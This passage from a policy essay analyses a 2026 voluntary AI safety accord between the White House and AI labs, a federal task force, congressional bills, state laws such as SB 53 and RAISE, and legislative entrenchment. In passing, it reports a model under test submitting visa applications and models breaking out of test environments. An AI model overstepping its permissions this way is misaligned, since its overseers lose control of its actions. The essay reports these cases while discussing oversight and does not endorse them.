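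Public companies already use a similar chain for their financial accounts. Managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of the board reads the results. The law requires the outside audit and a regulator inspects the auditors, but the accord has no such legal requirement or regulator. It also doesn't define what makes an AI auditor independent, and there is no accepted standard yet for auditing an AI model's alignment.

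The accord's reports go to the board, and the four layers don't require a company to show them to anyone outside the company. The layers also don't set a level of danger at which a company has to delay a release. A company could find a serious fault, report it to the committee, release the model while working on a fix, and argue that it had kept its word.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but that the companies commit to them regardless.

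The government promised almost nothing in writing, but there seems to be an unwritten exchange in which the companies police themselves and the administration holds back from regulating them. Both halves of this exchange are time-inconsistent. Once the companies have paid for auditors, the government can regulate them anyway. If the threat of regulation fades, the companies can cut the auditors' access and use the time saved to work on the next model.

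### The task force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence that summer, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a security risk. Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management, which blocked Claude on the day of Trump's February order. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

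Trump didn't say what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal the task force would assess AI's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the members also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that they didn't discuss new laws or rules. Clayton runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Michael is building a system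 for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems.

The task force had taken its first action, which concerned Anthropic, before that meeting. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders responded by warning every AI company that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The accord gives them no penalty to impose, although Anthropic knew from experience that officials could hurt a company in other ways.

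Michael's role could discourage labs from reporting. The D.C. Circuit has read the 2018 supply chain law to mean that a supplier can be a risk whatever its motives, so a frank report about a misbehaving model could become evidence for excluding the lab that sent it. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to suspend their licences. AI labs would probably report earlier and more fully if they could likewise report to a body that could not penalize them.

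### The December deadlines

On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on dates. The table matches the dates to the accord's four layers.

| Layer in the accord | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
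| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none. By New Year, anyone can ask each company whether it has named an auditor, and any company that has not will have missed a deadline it agreed to.

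The wording still gives the companies leeway. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meetings, so a company that tries and fails hasn't broken its promise. The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. Six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards, some of them very low. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have to hire auditors by a certain date, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

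The last deadline falls 12 days before the task force's work is due to end. An auditor hired in late December is unlikely to have tested a large lab's controls by then, so the task force may finish before the first full audit is complete unless Trump extends its work.

### The case for a voluntary accord

If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing. Regulation usually takes much longer. Biden's Commerce Department, for example, never finished its rule on reporting safety tests.

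Kupor argues that rigid legislation could be obsolete almost as soon as it passes. He told Curi that the worst approach would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it. He has a point, since a law written in 2024 might have covered what chatbots tell users in detail and barely addressed models that break out of their test environments. But Kydland and Prescott attacked this same argument for discretion in 1977. Anyone free to adapt a promise to new facts can also weaken it when it becomes burdensome.

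Supporters can also describe the accord as a trial run for a law. If auditors spend 2027 working out how to test a lab's controls, Congress could later require the methods that worked. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions open. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start".

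The 2023 commitments modestly support this argument because they led to more specific testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Congress never turned them into law, and the companies scored only 54 percent on average for keeping them.

### The case against it

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks. His point about the race is the hardest for the accord's supporters to answer, because a lab that delays a model to fix a fault loses customers to rivals that don't, and the accord neither compensates that lab nor restrains its rivals.

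The test for governments also works for a company's voluntary promise, without the terms for compensation and replacing a supplier. The company keeps its promise if its gain from breaking it is less than its loss on discovery, weighted by the chance of discovery:

G < pL.

Suppose a lab learns just before a release that one of its controls doesn't work. Fixing it would cost $300 million in delayed sales. If outsiders discovered that the lab had released the model without fixing it, the lab would lose $500 million through lawsuits, departing customers and angry officials. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $100 million and the lab releases the model unfixed. If an auditor raises the chance to 70 percent, the expected loss is $350 million and the lab fixes the control. So an audit can change a company's behaviour even though the accord has no penalty.

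The result also depends on L. If officials stopped caring and L fell to $400 million, the expected loss would be $280 million, and the lab would release the model despite the audit. An audit report that only the board sees raises p much less than a published one.

Critics also worry that the accord will take the place of a law. Trump opposes federal AI legislation. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI. Amodei and Zuckerberg may sincerely see the accord as a start, but they don't control what Congress does.

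### Obligations that could outlast the accord

The accord creates no legal duties, but complying with it could create some. A company that hires an auditor signs a contract, a board committee that reads a report learns what it contains, and a company that publishes a standard makes a public statement. Existing law attaches consequences to each of these, regardless of who is president.

A three-year contract between a lab and an auditor, signed in December 2026, would run until the end of 2029, almost a year into the next presidency. A one-year contract would come up for renewal twice before that president took office, and the lab could let it lapse either time without explaining why. If a lab ended a long contract early, the auditor could probably claim lost fees, but it couldn't insist on continuing the audit. The lab and the auditor could also agree to narrow the work, and the government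 would have no say because it isn't a party to the contract.

The lab also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient, as financial auditors sometimes have been. But auditing firms may also lobby for a law that requires audits.

Board duties are probably the strongest of these obligations. Curi reports that Kupor and other officials believe outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to traditional government oversight. The reasoning is that investors who lost money could sue for fraud if a company told them its controls worked while its board had a report showing that they didn't. Directors also have duties under state law. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore warnings about a serious risk. These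 duties existed before the accord, but a written report makes it much harder for a director to claim ignorance.

There are three reasons to doubt that this rivals regulation. First, these laws protect investors, so a fault that harms the public but not the share price may lead to no claim. Second, companies can protect themselves by disclosing the danger. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing already warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and an investor who bought shares after reading that would struggle to claim surprise. Third, shareholders seldom win cases over poor oversight, because they have to show bad faith and not just bad judgment. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can also replace directors who press him too hard.

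If a company publishes a standard and then breaks it, consumer protection law could apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. But state attorneys general enforce similar laws, and a president can't tell them to stop. This gives a published standard some protection against a change in Washington, as long as the company makes a claim that a court can check, such as "We test every model for its ability to hack before release," rather than a vague one like "we take security seriously."

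The accord doesn't clearly require companies to publish their standards. They agreed to announce a roadmap, but the standards are internal. A company can also rewrite a published standard, as Google did with its weapons pledge, and the new wording applies from then on.

### A distracted president, a new chair or a new administration

Each part of the accord depends on different people, so a change in Washington would affect some parts more than others. The table gives the likely effect of three such changes.

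| Feature | Trump loses interest | Clayton leaves | New president in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety teams | Stay, but companies can shrink them | Little effect | Companies decide |
| Auditors | Stay until their contracts end | Little effect | Stay if contracts are long or companies renew them |
| Board committees | Stay, but may meet less often | Little effect | Probably stay |
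| Internal standards | Companies can loosen them | Less pressure to raise them | Companies decide |
| Incident reports to the government | Probably dwindle | Michael's views matter more | New officials can drop or rename the system |
| Commerce Department model reviews | Probably continue | Little effect | The president can revoke the June order |
| Task force | Stops mattering | Loses its main coordinator | Probably ends |

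Trump could lose interest without announcing anything. The accidents and polls that led to the accord might fade, or another crisis might take up his time. Companies would then keep only the safety measures that suited them. Large labs already employ safety teams because customers expect reliable models, so they would probably keep those teams. The measures most at risk are the expensive ones that nobody outside the company can see, such as giving an auditor deep access to a model during training.

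Commerce's model reviews have better prospects because both sides gain from each review, as they did from each of the earlier tests. At the December meeting, officials and companies also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography, and agreed that these didn't pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Any administration would want to know about such discoveries before its adversaries do.

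The accord is quite exposed to leadership churn, such as Clayton's possible departure. He and the vice chairs all have other demanding jobs. Curi describes a divided administration in which Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow the labs. People expect Clayton to hold these camps together. If Michael replaced him as chair, the charter and the accord could stay the same while the task force asked companies for much less.

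A president who took office in January 2029 would have nothing to revoke, since the accord isn't an order. Biden's voluntary commitments survived Trump's return for the same reason, though the government ignored them. The new president would probably replace the task force and might rename the accord, whichever party had won. But if the companies had kept their promises until then, they would have two years of audit reports. A new administration that wanted to write a law could ask for the reports, and Congress could subpoena them if a company refused.

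## Proposals to put safety conditions into law

Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts, not procurement officials, should settle the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly because a lab and an agency can agree to drop a usage restriction without telling anyone outside the deal. She calls the current American approach "regulation by contract". A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a limit in OpenAI's agreement doesn't restrict how the Pentagon uses a rival's model. A statute can cover every supplier, and Congress would have to vote publicly to change it.

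The problem is probably growing. The administration is removing rules that no statute requires from the FAR and steering agencies towards faster, more flexible purchases. As these default rules disappear, Tillipman points out, more depends on the terms each company can negotiate.

The executive branch can also undo limits it sets for itself without a vote in Congress. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 memo, Trump ordered a sweeping revision of Biden's limits on military AI and urged officials to work more closely with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands.

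Even the argument against Anthropic's limits gives some support to putting limits in a statute. Thayer, who took the Pentagon's side, wrote that the people "most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war. Members of Congress answer to voters, and the Constitution lets them make rules for the armed forces, so a limit they enacted wouldn't be a private veto. But a statute doesn't address Michael's complaint that nobody can foresee every exception, and Congress would take longer than a vendor to grant one.

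### Bills in Congress

Military policy often becomes law through the annual defense authorization act. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added to the bill a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

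A law requiring human control would strengthen contracts the Pentagon has already signed. OpenAI's weapons clause, for example, would no longer depend mainly on a directive the secretary can change. The other suppliers agreed to "lawful operational use", so Congress can change what all their contracts allow by changing the law.

Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) write in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the Senate's steps left important gaps in protecting civilians. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits in the act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

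Congress nearly always passes a defense act in some form, which makes the act attractive to anyone with a contested provision. Congress had not finished the 2027 act by early December 2026. A draft from that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), covers water projects and forests as well as defense. But negotiators can trade a provision away in the last week, and if it survives, opponents can try to repeal it in the next year's act.

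In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill covering companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and report "concerning" behaviour, such as a model acting without a prompt. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report serious weaknesses in a model. At least every 90 days, each company would have to certify that its information was still accurate.

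A new secretary couldn't cancel these duties the way an official could cancel the reporting system Michael is building. But the secretary would write the detailed regulations and could make them easy to meet. A lab that reported faults in its models would also risk giving the Pentagon grounds to exclude it, as it would under Michael's system.

Congress could reduce that risk of retaliation by amending the 2018 supply chain law to cover only deceptive or hostile acts, as Judge Henderson read it. It could also bar an agency from excluding a supplier for enforcing a limit the agency had agreed to, or for reporting a fault on time. The Pentagon would still need a way to deal with a supplier that openly threatened to cut off a weapon system during a war. A separate power limited to that case, with advance notice and full court review, would be harder to abuse than the present one.

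### The bill that one senator stopped

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has led the effort to make safety testing mandatory. When Trump signed his June order on voluntary testing, Warner complained in *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026) that the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". In July he proposed mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

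In September a deal between the parties looked close. On the 10th, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a joint bill within a week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also have given AI companies a legal duty of care and overridden state AI laws. By the 29th the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

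That same day, as Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

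Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes Warner's bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The article also reports that Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, doubted that companies heading for record stock market listings would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

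Cruz said he shared the concern about safety and was still working on a bill with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But he thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

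The objection is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing in an article published that day. Cruz's worry about the board's power is reasonable. A board that can delay a release can favour one company over another, and a president might choose its members for that purpose. Review by judges would make such favouritism harder.

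Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January 2027, so Cruz will no longer chair his committee. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a federal safety law before then will probably need his agreement.

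Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) proposed that Congress first create a joint committee of both chambers with full power over AI, like the one it created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. Its members would have an ongoing reason to notice when an agency stopped following a law. The nuclear committee lasted about thirty years, but critics came to think it was too close to the industry.

### California and New York

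States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, when it uses outside reviewers and how it protects its model weights. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, takes a similar approach. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final agreement dropped the ban.

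| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must publish a plan | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Much the same group |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

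Suppose a lab's plan says that an outside expert will review each new model to check whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The lab then skips the review to release a model before a rival does. If the plan were voluntary, the lab would risk some bad publicity. Under SB 53, skipping the review breaks the law, and California's attorney general can sue the lab. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes violations more likely to be discovered.

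A $1 million fine would hardly deter a lab that could lose $300 million in sales by delaying a release. The law probably works more by increasing p, the chance of discovery, and L, the damage from being caught. Customers and investors may also take a court's finding more seriously than a journalist's.

Neither law sets a minimum level of safety. A lab can write a modest plan or weaken an existing one, although California makes it publish and explain any major change within 30 days. A rule like this would have allowed Google to remove its weapons pledge. The laws mainly stop a company from claiming to follow one policy while following another.

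These state laws can help with testing and reporting by labs, including those that sell to the Pentagon. They can't help with usage restrictions in federal contracts, because a state can't tell the Pentagon how to use what it buys. A lab could still give the White House accord some legal force by copying the accord's promised controls into the plan it publishes in California.

### The threat of federal preemption

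Congress can override, or *preempt*, state laws. In 2025 Cruz tried to ban state AI regulation through a budget bill, but senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban (Roll Call, 2025). That December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so a challenge threatens SB 53 only if judges agree that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for legislation, and Warner objected that its plan again threatened state laws.

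A June draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption would have covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers, so they would be obvious candidates for preemption.

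Supporters of preemption have a good argument that one national standard is easier to follow than fifty, and that a danger such as a bioweapon can cross state borders. The 99–1 vote was against a ban that came with no comparable federal safety rules, so it doesn't mean that 99 senators would protect SB 53 if preemption came with a federal testing law.

Such a deal would have its own time-inconsistency problem. The states would lose their laws at once, while federal testing would depend on officials not yet appointed and money Congress hadn't yet provided. South Carolina accepted plutonium on similar terms. Congress could protect the states by making preemption depend on performance. For example, state laws might apply again if the federal board went a year without testing any models.

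### Europe's delay

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and began postponing part of it before that part took effect. The rules on high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

The Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to make the change. It wanted the rules to start after it decided that the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most systems. The Parliament and the governments were willing to delay the rules but didn't want the Commission to decide when they would start. They preferred to fix the date at 2 December 2027, with August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

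A company that had already paid to comply gained little by acting early, and it may wait longer next time. A statute therefore doesn't prevent time inconsistency. But companies and campaigners had months to argue about the delay, and voters could find out who supported it. By contrast, Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office.

### Should a legislature bind its successors?

The strongest democratic objection to locking in safety conditions is that voters should be able to change policy on military AI by electing a government that wants a different one. People who feared Hegseth's policies in 2026 might want to bind every later secretary, but a lasting rule would also bind a secretary they trusted. Future citizens will bear the consequences of a rule they had no vote on.

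Early rules about a fast-changing technology may also be wrong. SB 53 uses a threshold of training computing power to identify the largest models. If labs learn to build dangerous models with less, the law will not cover them. A ban on autonomous weapons could do more harm than a mistaken threshold if machines became better than soldiers at sparing civilians, or if an enemy attacked too quickly for people to respond. Leading companies may also influence early rules in ways that burden smaller rivals, and they would then lobby to keep those rules.

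American law already supports the objectors. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". Congress can declare a law permanent, but the next Congress can repeal it by an ordinary vote. But Marshall added that repealing a law doesn't undo what people have already done under it. Georgia had sold land by statute, and its next legislature couldn't take the land back from later buyers by cancelling the sale.

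In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that neither the Constitution nor good policy supports the ban on legislatures binding their successors. They thought Congress should be free to pass a statute that a later Congress couldn't repeal for a set period, or could repeal only by a larger majority. Legislatures already tie their successors' hands by borrowing money, signing contracts and building things that are expensive to remove. Entrenchment may be a more direct way to make a commitment, and an effective commitment could encourage people to invest, as Kydland and Prescott would expect.

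The law professors John Roberts (not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that entrenching ordinary laws is both unconstitutional and undemocratic. A party that expected to lose the next election could keep the winners from repealing its program. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argued the same year that if repealing a law takes a two-thirds vote, passing it should too, because otherwise a narrow majority could bind a much larger one.

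The critics of formal entrenchment have the better case, at least for AI. Posner and Vermeule are right that governments bind their successors all the time, for example by borrowing, but unlike the size of a debt, the burden of a rule about future AI models is unknown. A narrow majority that entrenched a ban on vendor limits would also do lasting damage to safety. Ordinary statutes already have some protection because the House, the Senate and usually the president must agree to repeal them. Agencies created by statute have also tended to outlast other agencies.

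Early rules may turn out to be wrong. This is a stronger objection to a ban on autonomous weapons than to a limit on mass surveillance, because better models could make the weapons ban unnecessary. Congress would therefore risk less by making the surveillance limit hard to reverse.

### Ways to slow a reversal

An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a rule, but its effect depends on whether the rule imposes a ban or grants a power. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 without a repeal. Section 702, a surveillance power that lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies, also has an expiry date, so officials who wanted to keep it had to seek renewal in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

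Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 60 percent chance of supporting a surveillance limit five years from now. A limit with no expiry date is repealed only if all three oppose it, so its chance of surviving is about 94 percent (1 − 0.4³). A limit that expires that year survives only if all three support renewing it, a chance of about 22 percent (0.6³). The gap is smaller when one party controls all three. Congress can still review the issue regularly if it puts the expiry date on a permission instead of on the limit. For example, a law could let the Pentagon use AI on purchased data about Americans until 2030 and forbid it afterwards.

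A fixed penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. In the earlier example, a government gained 30 by breaking a condition, had a 50 percent chance of being caught, and would lose 35 if it was. A penalty of more than 25 would raise its expected loss above 30. Congress can set a penalty of any size, but labs can't easily put one like this in a contract. Courts refuse to enforce payments that punish a breach rather than estimate the loss from it, and a lab's own loss may be close to zero.

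In 2001, Congress let people sue the government for willful violations of certain wiretapping and intelligence rules and receive at least $10,000 each. The Judgment Fund pays the award, and the agency must repay the fund from its operating budget. By contrast, nuclear waste damages put no pressure on the Energy Department because they did not come out of its budget. If a law like the 2001 one covered AI, unlawfully tracking 50,000 people could cost an agency $500 million. But people would first have to find out that they had been tracked, and secrecy would often prevent that.

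Requiring notice to Congress is less demanding but weaker. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. The notice comes after the change, and a new legal interpretation of the same text might not count as a change. Congress could require 60 days' notice before any change, including a new legal interpretation, which would give members time to hold hearings or pass a law. It couldn't give one chamber a veto, because the Supreme Court rejected one-chamber vetoes in 1983.

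Officials can also treat notice as a formality, as Hegseth did in his letters to congressional committees about Anthropic. The letters did not stop the designation, but Judge Lin later found evidence in their omissions that Hegseth hadn't followed the law.

A condition is also more secure if every vendor insists on it, since the Pentagon can't escape it by changing supplier. But voluntary agreement among vendors is fragile. If four rivals each have an independent 80 percent chance of holding firm, the chance that all four do is about 41 percent. Labs that promised one another to refuse the Pentagon's terms might also break antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay. A joint refusal over surveillance might fare better than one over pay, but it would be risky. Competitors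 can generally lobby together without breaking antitrust law, so it would be safer for labs that want the same limit to ask Congress to impose it on all of them.
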